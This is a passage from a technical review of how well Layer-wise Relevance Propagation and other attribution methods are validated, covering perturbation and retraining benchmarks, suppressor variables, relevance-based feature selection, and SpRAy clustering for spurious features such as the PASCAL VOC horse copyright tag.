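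Binder and colleagues measured the drop after the softmax, whereas a relevance map usually divides up the score before it. The probability can fall without any change in that score. Suppose two classes have scores of 5 and 1, so the first has a probability of 0.98. If blurring a patch raises the second score to 5, the first class's probability falls to 0.5, although the score that LRP explained hasn't changed. They acknowledge that masked images are partly implausible and that altering the patches differently would change the measurements. Still, the advantage held for three architectures with a fairly gentle replacement, which makes it better evidence for LRP than the 2015 comparison.

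The language-model results reported above favoured LRP over gradients but did not settle which version of LRP is best. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) adds a test on 60 cases where language models had failed realistic benchmark tasks. Perturbing inputs according to AttnLRP or CP-LRP scores fixed the failure in every case, while the gradient baseline sometimes did not. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the LRP scores captured the governing constraint better than the gradient did. The paper treats the two LRP methods as interchangeable for this kind of diagnosis. That is reasonable on this evidence, but the test reveals little about how they differ because both succeeded in every case.

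### Pictures in which only one object matters

Another approach leaves the inputs unchanged and uses a task where the relevant inputs are known. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-generated pictures of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns a single object, whose exact pixels are known from the software that drew the picture. Another 100,000 questions involve counting or comparing objects, and there are several defensible ways to decide which objects are relevant to them.

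Two measures compare a relevance map with the outline of the target object. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies inside the outline. For rank accuracy, if the object covers $K$ pixels, the experimenters take the $K$ highest-scoring pixels and count what fraction of them belong to it. On the simple questions, LRP scored as follows:

| Region counted as correct | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
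|---|---|---|
| The target object | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| All objects in the picture | 0.96 | 0.74 |

LRP placed most of its relevance on the right object, and most of the rest on other objects rather than the background. Relevance on other objects isn't necessarily a mistake, since a network might determine whether a sphere is tiny by comparing it with its neighbours. The network may also recognise an object from only part of its surface, so a rank accuracy of 0.73 doesn't mean that a quarter of the map is wrong.

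These results are more informative than localisation on photographs, where a method that always highlighted the centre would often hit the object. In CLEVR-XAI, the objects lie at random positions and the question determines which of them matters, so a map that highlighted every object would have low mass accuracy for the target. LRP can evidently pick out one object among several. However, changing the question changes the network's hidden activations, while choosing a different class to explain doesn't. Good results here therefore don't refute the earlier finding that z+ maps hardly depend on the class.

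Two design choices limit what the results show. Arras and colleagues converted each map to positive values before measuring it, which discards the difference between evidence for and against an answer. They also tried several variants of each attribution method and ten ways of combining the colour channels, and reported the best result for each method and measure. They acknowledge this and note that users normally have no such benchmark to tune on. Someone who applies LRP to a new network should expect somewhat worse results.

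### Inputs that cannot have mattered

CLEVR-XAI assumes that the network uses the object the question asks about. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) avoids that assumption with a test called DiFull, which arranges four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid, passes each one through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier. The other three photographs can't affect the score for the top-left one, so any relevance assigned to them is an error. The photograph in the opposite corner shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

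Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both pictures because it averages its gradients over the whole grid, so it can't distinguish the picture that was used from the one that wasn't. The original paper did not test LRP, but the extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested it on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. LRP's results were nearly perfect, as were those of the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

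This is a weak endorsement, because all these methods work backwards through the network's connections, and no connections lead to the other pictures. LRP failed only on the specially altered VGG-19 described earlier. The test also doesn't measure how a method divides relevance within the correct picture, so a map could put all the relevance on a patch of grass beside the dog and still get a perfect score.

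The extended version also reports a harder test in which all four photographs pass through the network together. It measures the share of positive relevance that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, which is 0.25 for an even spread. LRP with the z+ rule in most convolutional layers and LRP-ε above them did very well, including at the pixel level, where the other methods that work backwards through the network did little better than an even spread.

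With LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, LRP gave poor results at the pixels for γ values up to 0.01 and good results for larger ones. The paper's explanation is that rules favouring positive contributions preserve the signs that relevance has in the last convolutional layer. If LRP-ε has already identified the right picture at that layer, the layers below can hardly change the result. The high score therefore depends mostly on the top of the network, and negative contributions in the lower layers have little influence on the map, even though they influence the prediction.

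Some of the gap is also due to noise in the other maps. Once blurred with a very wide filter, the Integrated Gradients maps for VGG-19 located the right picture better than Grad-CAM did. Relevance outside the right picture also isn't always an error in this test, because when the grid contains two breeds of dog, the features of one can raise the score of the other.

### What a good score supports

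A removal test grades a whole ranking, and a ranking can do well although deleting its top input changes nothing. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give a small network that can illustrate this:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(6x_2 - 5x_1).$$

When both inputs are 1, each ReLU outputs 1 and the z+ rule gives the inputs equal relevance. Vukadin and colleagues argue that $x_2$ deserves more because its positive contribution is 6, while that of $x_1$ is 2. A deletion test supports them, since the output stays lower when $x_2$ is removed first. Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves the output at 2, and then setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, the output rises from 2 to 6 before falling to 0. The test therefore ranks $x_2$ higher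 even though removing it alone does not change the output.

Their own rule, absLRP, takes the size of all contributions into account. They report that it beat existing methods on VGG, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, as judged by a new measure that combines faithfulness, robustness and localisation into one score. The combined score is convenient for choosing a method, but predicting the effect of a deletion requires the faithfulness score separately, because a map can improve on robustness and localisation without predicting deletions any better.

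AOPC also depends on the network being explained. When Samek and colleagues repeated their test at successive stages of training on CIFAR-10, AOPC rose with the network's accuracy. A higher AOPC on one network than on another may therefore reflect better training rather than a better explanation.

Training models on masked inputs could solve the problem of unnatural masks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a model called Steerling-8B to restore words hidden behind a mask symbol, with the hidden share varying from none to all of the text. Through this training, the symbol comes to mean that there is no information at its position, so the model can handle inputs with masked words. However, the training masks are placed at random, while a removal test hides the most informative words together, a pattern that would be rare in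 training. Networks trained without masks, including most of the image classifiers discussed here, don't have this advantage.

Suppose LRP has done best in a blurred-patch test on a particular ResNet-50, and its map for a horse photograph highlights a watermark. The user then has some reason to expect that blurring the watermark will lower this network's "horse" score, but running the network again on the blurred photograph is a more reliable check. Covering the watermark with a grey box is a different intervention and needs its own run.

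## Does a low score mean that a feature can be dropped from the data?

The removal tests described so far mostly keep the model's weights fixed. But dropping a column from the training data means training a new model, and relevance scores describe only the old one. Neither a low nor a high score therefore shows whether the new model would need the column.

### Identical columns

In the simplest version of the earlier example of height in centimetres and inches, the two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are identical and the trained model is $f = x_1$. LRP then assigns all the relevance to $x_1$, but removing either column and retraining does not hurt performance unless the other column is removed too.

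The training data cannot determine how a model divides its weight between the two columns. When both contain the value 6, all of these models output 6:

| Model | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 6 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 18 | −12 |

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours the equal split. If 50 identical columns share a signal equally, each gets 2% of the relevance that a single column would get. An engineer who drops every column scoring below 5% of the highest score may delete all 50 at once and lose the signal.

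Unwanted information can remain in the data in the same way. Suppose both columns record which hospital treated the patient, and an engineer drops $x_1$ because its high relevance shows that the model relies on it. The retrained model can still get the hospital from $x_2$, which previously had no relevance.

Real columns are seldom identical, but strong correlations have similar effects. *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* (2022) examined a network that distinguishes jets, or sprays of particles, produced by Higgs bosons from background jets. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random Higgs jet above a random background jet, was 99.02%. The paper calculated average relevance with LRP-γ, set each feature to zero in the trained network, and finally retrained without some of the features. Three of them gave conflicting results:

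| Feature | Average relevance | Set to zero in the trained network | Left out in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative momentum and relative energy of a secondary vertex | Low | Very large drop in AUC | No discernible effect |
| Track quality | High | Large drop in AUC | No discernible effect |

The network was retrained without these three features and 14 others that had little effect in the masking test, and its AUC was 99.00%. The drop of 0.02 percentage points is no larger than the standard deviation across ten trainings of the original network with different random seeds.

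The two vertex features correlate strongly with each other and with a third feature, the vertex's momentum across the beam, which received high relevance. Track quality has nearly the same distribution for both kinds of jet, so it hardly helps distinguish them. The paper suggests that track quality contributes to both class scores and that the softmax cancels the effect. LRP explains a score before the softmax, so it still shows the contribution. The masking result may also be misleading, because a track quality of zero means that the track is missing.

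### Columns that cancel noise

A column can also be useful without containing any information about the target. Let $s$ be the target and $n$ noise that is independent of it, and suppose the data and the model are

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It contains no information about $s$ on its own, but without it the model cannot remove the noise from $x_1$.

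When $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2, and their relevances are 3 and −2. When $s = 1$ and $n = -1$, the inputs are 0 and −1, and their relevances are 0 and 1. In the second case, all the relevance goes to the column that cannot predict anything by itself.

Dropping $x_2$ nevertheless makes the predictions much less accurate. If $s$ and $n$ have equal variance, the correlation between $x_1$ and $s$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, whereas the original model's output matched $s$ exactly. If $s$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $n$ is normally distributed, the best classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right about 84% of the time, while the original model is always right.

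Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, trace this example to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others and analyse a more general version, in which the noise in the two columns is only partly correlated. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ times the weight of $x_1$, where $c$ is the correlation and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weight of $x_2$ is slightly larger in size than that of $x_1$, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular explanation methods also performed poorly on a benchmark of linear data with suppressors.

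Suppressors occur in ordinary data too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading. In photographs, lighting or weather can be suppressors.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows how the noise gets into LRP's scores. In the example with $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the input (3, 2) is the sum of a signal (1, 0) and a distractor (2, 2). For a linear model, LRP-0 multiplies each part by the weights, here 1 and −1, so the signal contributes (1, 0) to the relevance and the distractor contributes (2, −2). The distractor's contributions cancel in the output but remain in the individual scores.

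Their remedy, PatternAttribution, uses the training data to estimate how each input varies with the output, and multiplies that estimate by the input's weight. Here $x_1$ rises by 1 when the output rises by 1, and $x_2$ does not vary with the output, so the relevances become 1 and 0.

Whether the original −2 was a mistake depends on the question being asked. Haufe and colleagues argue that an important feature should have a statistical association with the target. LRP fails by that standard, as do Integrated Gradients and common forms of Shapley values. They also object to removal tests, with or without retraining, because removing $x_2$ lowers accuracy and so makes these methods look faithful. But that loss of accuracy matters to someone deciding whether to drop $x_2$, and PatternAttribution's score of zero would wrongly suggest that it could be dropped. LRP's −2 correctly describes what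 the model subtracted, though it doesn't show that the subtraction removed noise.

Dropping a suppressor can even strengthen an unwanted influence. Suppose $n$ reflects a protected attribute such as age. The original model subtracts $n$, so its output, $s$, does not depend on $n$. If an engineer removes $x_2$ to stop the model from using age, the new model has only $x_1$, whose correlation with $n$ is 0.71. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn that a protected attribute may receive a high score because the model uses it to remove related variation from other inputs.

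### Pooling scores over a dataset

Dropping a column affects every prediction, so engineers need to combine the scores from many samples to rank the columns. The ranking can change depending on how they combine the scores.

The simplest approach is to average the signed scores, but a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others can then appear irrelevant. This happens with the suppressor. If the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average relevance over all cases with $s = 1$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 1.17 and 0.80, which at least shows that the model uses both features.

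Averaging absolute values prevents this cancellation, but it can still hide a feature that matters only in rare cases. For example, if a test result has a relevance of 10 for one patient in a hundred and zero for the others, its average is 0.1. It would rank below a column with a relevance of 0.2 for everyone, even if it were decisive for patients with a rare disease. Averaging separately for each class or patient group makes such cases easier to find.

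Even an average absolute relevance of exactly zero doesn't prove that a column is unused. Consider the network

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

and a dataset in which $x$ is always −1 or 2. The output is 0 for −1 and 1 for 2, so it depends entirely on $x$. But the function is flat around both values, so LRP-0 with biases in the denominator gives $x$ a relevance of zero every time.

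SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has a related problem. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which all the data points lie on a ring and one feature's SHAP value is zero at every point, although the function's output varies with that feature. The paper studies a version of SHAP that replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the others, which creates points off the ring. The function's values at those points can make the feature's contributions cancel.

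They solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the SHAP values. They prove that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value is small on the shuffled data, leaving the feature out has little effect on the function. The guarantee doesn't extend to LRP-0. Shuffling would not help in the example above, because the network has only one input and shuffling a single column only reorders its values. The proof also covers only an existing function, not the accuracy of a new model trained without the feature.

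### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test that includes retraining. They called it ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a network and score the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
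3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better method. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting, because results vary slightly between training runs.

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures had an accuracy of 76.68%. Removing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the pictures looking unfamiliar to the original network or from its reliance on pixels that a new network could do without.

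Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal on any of the three photograph collections. Two methods that score noisy copies of the image, then average the squared scores or take their variance, did far better. Averaging the scores without squaring them did worse than using a single set of scores. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, so these results are a reason for caution about attribution methods in general rather than direct evidence against LRP.

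Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained information about the label. The other 12 were deliberately ranked as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed in this order, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. The 12 inputs shared noise with the informative four, so the original model could use them as suppressors to cancel that noise. The retrained models could presumably cancel it by comparing the four remaining inputs.

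Redundancy makes ROAR harder to interpret. If accuracy stays high, the removed inputs may have contained no useful information, or the remaining inputs may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing larger and larger shares of the inputs and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would occur when the last copy of the information is removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing pixels selected using Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels were gone.

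### Rewarding the shape of the mask

A map can also do better on ROAR for reasons unrelated to the model. As with ROAD, blurring a finished map often improves its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* proves, using the data processing inequality from information theory, that blurring can't add information about the model, so the improvement must have another cause.

The paper gives an example with two inputs that are independent coin flips and a label that always equals the first. Suppose the attribution map for one model ranks the first input higher, while the map for another model ranks the second higher. Removing the higher-ranked input and retraining, as ROAR does, gives an accuracy of 50% for the first model's map and 100% for the second's. If someone processes both maps so that the first input always ranks higher, accuracy is 50% for both. This counts as a better result, although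 the maps no longer differ between the models. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can differ from what the original model used.

On real photographs, the shape of the removed area has a strong effect. The paper compared removing random single pixels from bird photographs with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither method uses a model to choose what to remove.

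| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large missing rectangle. This helps explain why maps with solid areas do better. Across three datasets, blurring the maps lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. The smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had found the same pattern on a smaller scale, when smoothing one method's maps made it perform about as well as two methods with smoother maps.

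ROAR also removes different pixels from each image, while dropping a column removes the same variable from every sample. A good ROAR result for an attribution method therefore doesn't show that the method's dataset-wide ranking is a good guide to which columns to drop.

### Selecting variables by relevance

*Explainability* (2021) used LRP to drop whole variables from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use to test fault detection. The paper trained a network on 52 variables and averaged their LRP-ε scores over the correctly classified samples. It then dropped the variables below a threshold, initially 1% of the highest average, and retrained the network. It repeated this as long as accuracy on the validation data did not fall.

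| Task | Inputs before and after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 52 → 24 | 91.55% | 93.23% |
| Identifying the fault | 52 → 33 | 81.90% | 83.15% |
| Identifying the fault, with ten earlier readings per variable | 363 → 235 | 83.08% | 88.41% |

Accuracy improved in all three cases, which shows that these networks could do without many of their inputs. The paper reports no comparison with dropping the same number of inputs at random, so the improvement doesn't show that LRP chose them well. The sizes of the hidden layers also changed between rounds, which may account for some of the gains. One step of the published procedure calculates relevance on the test data, although another passage refers to the training data. If the test data influenced the selection, the reported accuracy is probably too high.

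The published formula for the current readings averages signed scores, so a variable with a large negative average would fall below the threshold and be dropped, however strongly the network relied on it. The formula for inputs with earlier readings avoids this problem by using absolute values.

The paper adds earlier readings only for the variables kept in the initial selection, on the grounds that if a variable's current value is not correlated with the output, its earlier values won't be either. But a variable with low relevance can still be correlated with the output, as the identical columns show. A variable might also affect the plant only after a delay, in which case its earlier readings could matter more than the current one.

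Schiller, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Relevance-based Feature Masking*, applied a similar idea to underwater recordings, with the aim of detecting orca calls. Three pretrained image or sound networks converted each recording into a list of learned features, and a small classifier with one hidden layer used these to separate orcas from noise. Schiller and colleagues scored the features with Deep Taylor Decomposition and averaged the scores over the dataset. They then kept the 512 features with the highest averages, set the others to zero and trained a new classifier. In another version, they removed the features with above-average relevance from each recording instead. The table shows the AUC on the development data:

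| Source of the features | All features | Top 512 | Above-average relevance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 0.9077 | 0.9077 | 0.8798 |
| Inception V3 | 0.8844 | 0.8829 | 0.8736 |
| InceptionResNet V2 | 0.8852 | 0.8871 | 0.8717 |
| All three combined | 0.9000 | 0.9007 | 0.8880 |

The result for the top 512 VGGish features is uninformative because VGGish produces exactly 512 features, so the mask removed none. For the other networks, keeping only the top 512 made almost no difference. Removing the most relevant features lowered the AUC by less than 0.03 in every case. The drop suggests that the scores identified useful information, but the remaining features could evidently replace much of it.

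Sixt and colleagues mention this study as an example of using attribution methods that can lose information from the later layers. That problem is probably less serious here, since relevance passed through only a small classifier instead of a deep network.

Schiller and colleagues found masking most useful when they combined several classifiers. Their best combination had an AUC of 0.919 on the development data and 0.916 on the test data, where the competition's baseline had 0.866. The five best combinations all included classifiers trained on masked features. However, Schiller and colleagues chose among about 2,000 combinations, and their published ranking doesn't show how well several classifiers trained on unmasked features would have done together. Much of the lead over the baseline may come from the pretrained networks, since VGGish alone reached 0.908 on the development data.

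Like the chemical plant study, the paper reports no results for an equal number of randomly chosen features. This comparison matters because retrained networks can tolerate the random removal of most of their inputs, as Hooker and colleagues found when they removed 90% of the pixels. If 512 random features had also given an AUC of about 0.88, the result would show that the features were redundant, not that relevance was a good way to select them.

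## Can relevance maps locate an unwanted feature across a dataset?

Relevance maps have helped people notice unwanted features in image datasets, such as watermarks, but they have been much less reliable for identifying which images contain them. Removing a watermark from a collection of photographs requires both steps, whereas an engineer can drop a named column from every row of a table at once.

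### The horse classifier

The best-known discovery concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, which researchers had used as a benchmark for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that computes fixed descriptors of small image patches, summarises them in one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to that list. LRP works on this model too, using the flat rule to spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels in its patch.

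The network and the Fisher vector classifier scored about equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures with horses above pictures without. But the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the classifier's relevance lay in the lower left corner, on a copyright tag from a website of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag.

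When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier predicted "horse". It also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones. These tests confirm that the trained model's output depended on the tag. A model retrained on untagged pictures might rely more on the hurdles at riding competitions, which the original classifier also used.

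This case is weak evidence of how often neural networks rely on such tags, because the network in the comparison did not use the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier describes several areas of the image separately, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use. The network had also been trained on many more images of animals, from the much larger ImageNet collection.

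### How SpRAy sorts relevance maps

If a fifth of the images in a class contain a tag, someone who looks at ten random maps has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged image. If only one image in a hundred contains it, the chance is about 10%. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few from each.

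1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, for example by adding up the relevance in each cell of a 20-by-20 grid.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Write the links as a matrix $W$, with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has, and compute the eigenvectors of $L = D - W$ that have the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every map. These coordinates are the spectral embedding.
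5. Group the maps by their coordinates, using a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means.
6. Look at the images and maps in each group and judge whether the model has a valid reason for its predictions.

Suppose there are six maps, of which three highlight a horse and three a tag, and each is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues of $L$ are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. If one horse map is also linked to one tag map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. The second eigenvector gives the horse maps coordinates of 1, 1 and 0.56 and the tag maps −0.56, −1 and −1, so a clustering algorithm can easily separate them. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which lets them compare classes of different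 sizes.)

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one group, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups both showed the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, so the groups reflected how the classifier worked and not just how the pictures looked.

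The tag probably formed two groups because resizing portrait and landscape pictures to the same square puts it in different places. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it may fail to group images in which the same unwanted object appears in different places. Delzer and Bender point out that users can instead cluster the relevance of a hidden layer, where different channels may respond to different concepts. This can also help with concepts that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast.

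Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag when they ran SpRAy on the horse pictures. Their new discovery was that the neural network had learned to use padding as evidence for aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain strips of blue sky. They had missed the network's use of these strips when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed what SpRAy had suggested. This is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse case because nobody had suspected the feature. It also shows that the remedy may be to change how software prepares the images, not the photographs themselves.

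### Biases in tissue images

If a bias leaves an obvious mark, a relevance map can expose it without clustering. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) studied three biases in microscope images of tumours. They fine-tuned GoogLeNet to recognise cancer in patches of 200 by 200 pixels. They computed the maps using LRP-ε in the final layer and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers.

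In one dataset of 2,116 images, the label of each patch depended only on the cell at its centre. A network trained on these patches concentrated on the centre and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere, although it did well on test patches labelled the same way. Another network, trained on random crops of the same patches, spread its relevance more evenly and had a 5% higher AUC.

Hägele and colleagues added an artificial feature to one class by replacing a 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer patch. The square covered only 25 of the patch's 40,000 pixels and was close in colour to stained tissue, so it was hardly visible in some patches. The network reached 100% accuracy on the test data, but its relevance maps highlighted the square instead of the tissue. A map of a single affected patch was enough to reveal the problem.

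For the last bias, they left necrotic (dead) tissue out of the training data. The network then mistook large parts of this tissue for cancer, and about half of the necrotic areas they examined had positive relevance on average. They note that this approach can find a missing type of tissue only if the model misclassifies it.

These experiments show that LRP can display very small, localised features, but the researchers knew in advance what to look for. The corner square is an unusually clear case, because nothing in a corner should matter to every cancer diagnosis. Relevance in the middle of a patch looks less suspicious, since many datasets centre the object of interest. Someone who sees relevance on necrotic tissue still has to recognise that the tissue is dead.

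### A harder test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could label every image in a dataset according to whether it contained an unwanted feature. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of these tasks:

| Dataset | What the model should recognise | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person smiles | Opacity of a watermark |
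| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 2% of class A and 98% of class B had the spurious feature. In the asymmetric version, 50% of class A and 2% of class B had it. Each minority group therefore had eight training and two validation images. Follicles was left unchanged, with its natural correlation between size and maturity.

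For SpRAy, Delzer and Bender computed maps with Concept Relevance Propagation, a variant of LRP that can restrict relevance to chosen channels of the network. The table shows results for four groups in each dataset, in this order: class A without the feature, class A with it, class B without it, and class B with it. For colour cast, "with" means one of the two hospitals. The true group sizes were 490, 10, 10 and 490 in the symmetric versions; 250, 250, 490 and 10 in the asymmetric versions; and 401, 125, 114 and 660 in Follicles. Each cell gives the number of images SpRAy put in the group and, in brackets, the share of them that belonged there.

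| Dataset | Class A, without | Class A, with | Class B, without | Class B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 490 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 11 (81.8%) | 489 (99.8%) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 248 (99.2%) | 252 (98.4%) | 491 (99.8%) | 9 (100%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 470 (99.1%) | 30 (20.0%) | 12 (58.3%) | 488 (99.4%) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | – | – | 11 (72.7%) | 489 (99.6%) |
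| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 195 (71.3%) | 299 (64.5%) | 489 (99.8%) | 11 (81.8%) |
| Follicles | 434 (87.3%) | 92 (76.1%) | 145 (63.4%) | 629 (96.5%) |

SpRAy gave no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond or for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling. The high percentages for the largest groups mean little, because labeling every image in a class a majority image would be right 98% of the time.

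For symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images of unsmiling people in the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there, and it missed four of the group's ten true members. In the other minority group, seven of 12 labels were correct. Random selection would be right only 2% of the time, so SpRAy narrowed the search considerably. A person could quickly check 30 images, but an engineer who skipped that check would wrongly delete or edit 24 of them. When Delzer and Bender used the labels to repair the models, poorer labels generally led to weaker corrections.

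### Why the clusters failed

Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms, but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. They therefore drew most of the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots of the spectral embedding. UMAP plots separated groups more sharply than t-SNE plots but tended to break up the majority group, which could suggest strategies that did not exist.

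The choice of layer had a larger effect than any other setting. On symmetric Squares, maps from a middle layer separated bright backgrounds from dark ones better than maps from the second-to-last layer. On most of the other datasets, layers near the output worked best. Finding a good layer took much trial and error, and Delzer and Bender could recognise a good result because they knew which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their labels, so the accuracies in the table probably overstate what an ordinary audit would achieve.

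On CelebA, heatmaps that were easy to interpret often failed to produce useful clusters, while less clear heatmaps of Squares often worked well. Delzer and Bender suggest that maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups. A propagation rule that produces attractive or well-localised heatmaps may therefore still be a poor choice for SpRAy.

Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by a different feature. A few Camelyon17 images were partly covered by a black bar, and by chance all of them were in class A. SpRAy separated these images instead of the ones with the minority colour cast. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour rather than gender.

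These clusters count as failures if the aim is to label a known feature, but they could be useful discoveries in an open-ended audit. The black bar was associated with one class in the training data, so the network may have learned to use it. But the bar also hides tissue, which changes where relevance can fall and could make the maps similar even if the network ignored the bar. Covering the bar or pasting it onto other images would help settle this, as similar tests did for the copyright tag. Delzer and Bender did not investigate these features further because they had no correct labels for them.

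### How much the small groups explain

The minority groups made up only 2% of their class, compared with about a fifth for the tagged horse pictures. With only ten examples, the maps may have had too little in common to form a cluster. So the CelebA Smiling results don't show that SpRAy would fail on a watermark that appeared in hundreds of images.

But small groups can't fully explain SpRAy's errors. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, class A had 250 images from each hospital, yet only 71.3% and 64.5% of the labels in that class were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. Each group in Follicles had more than 100 images, but accuracy for two of the groups was only 63.4% and 76.1%. SpRAy also failed on the asymmetric CelebA datasets, where class A was evenly divided.

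The labels SpRAy had to reproduce may be part of the problem. Every picture in CelebA Smiling had a watermark, and the researchers divided the pictures at an opacity of 50%. Watermarks at 49% and 51% were therefore in different groups, although the model probably treated them almost identically. Many follicles were also close to the boundary between small and large. The copyright tag was easier because it was either present or absent.

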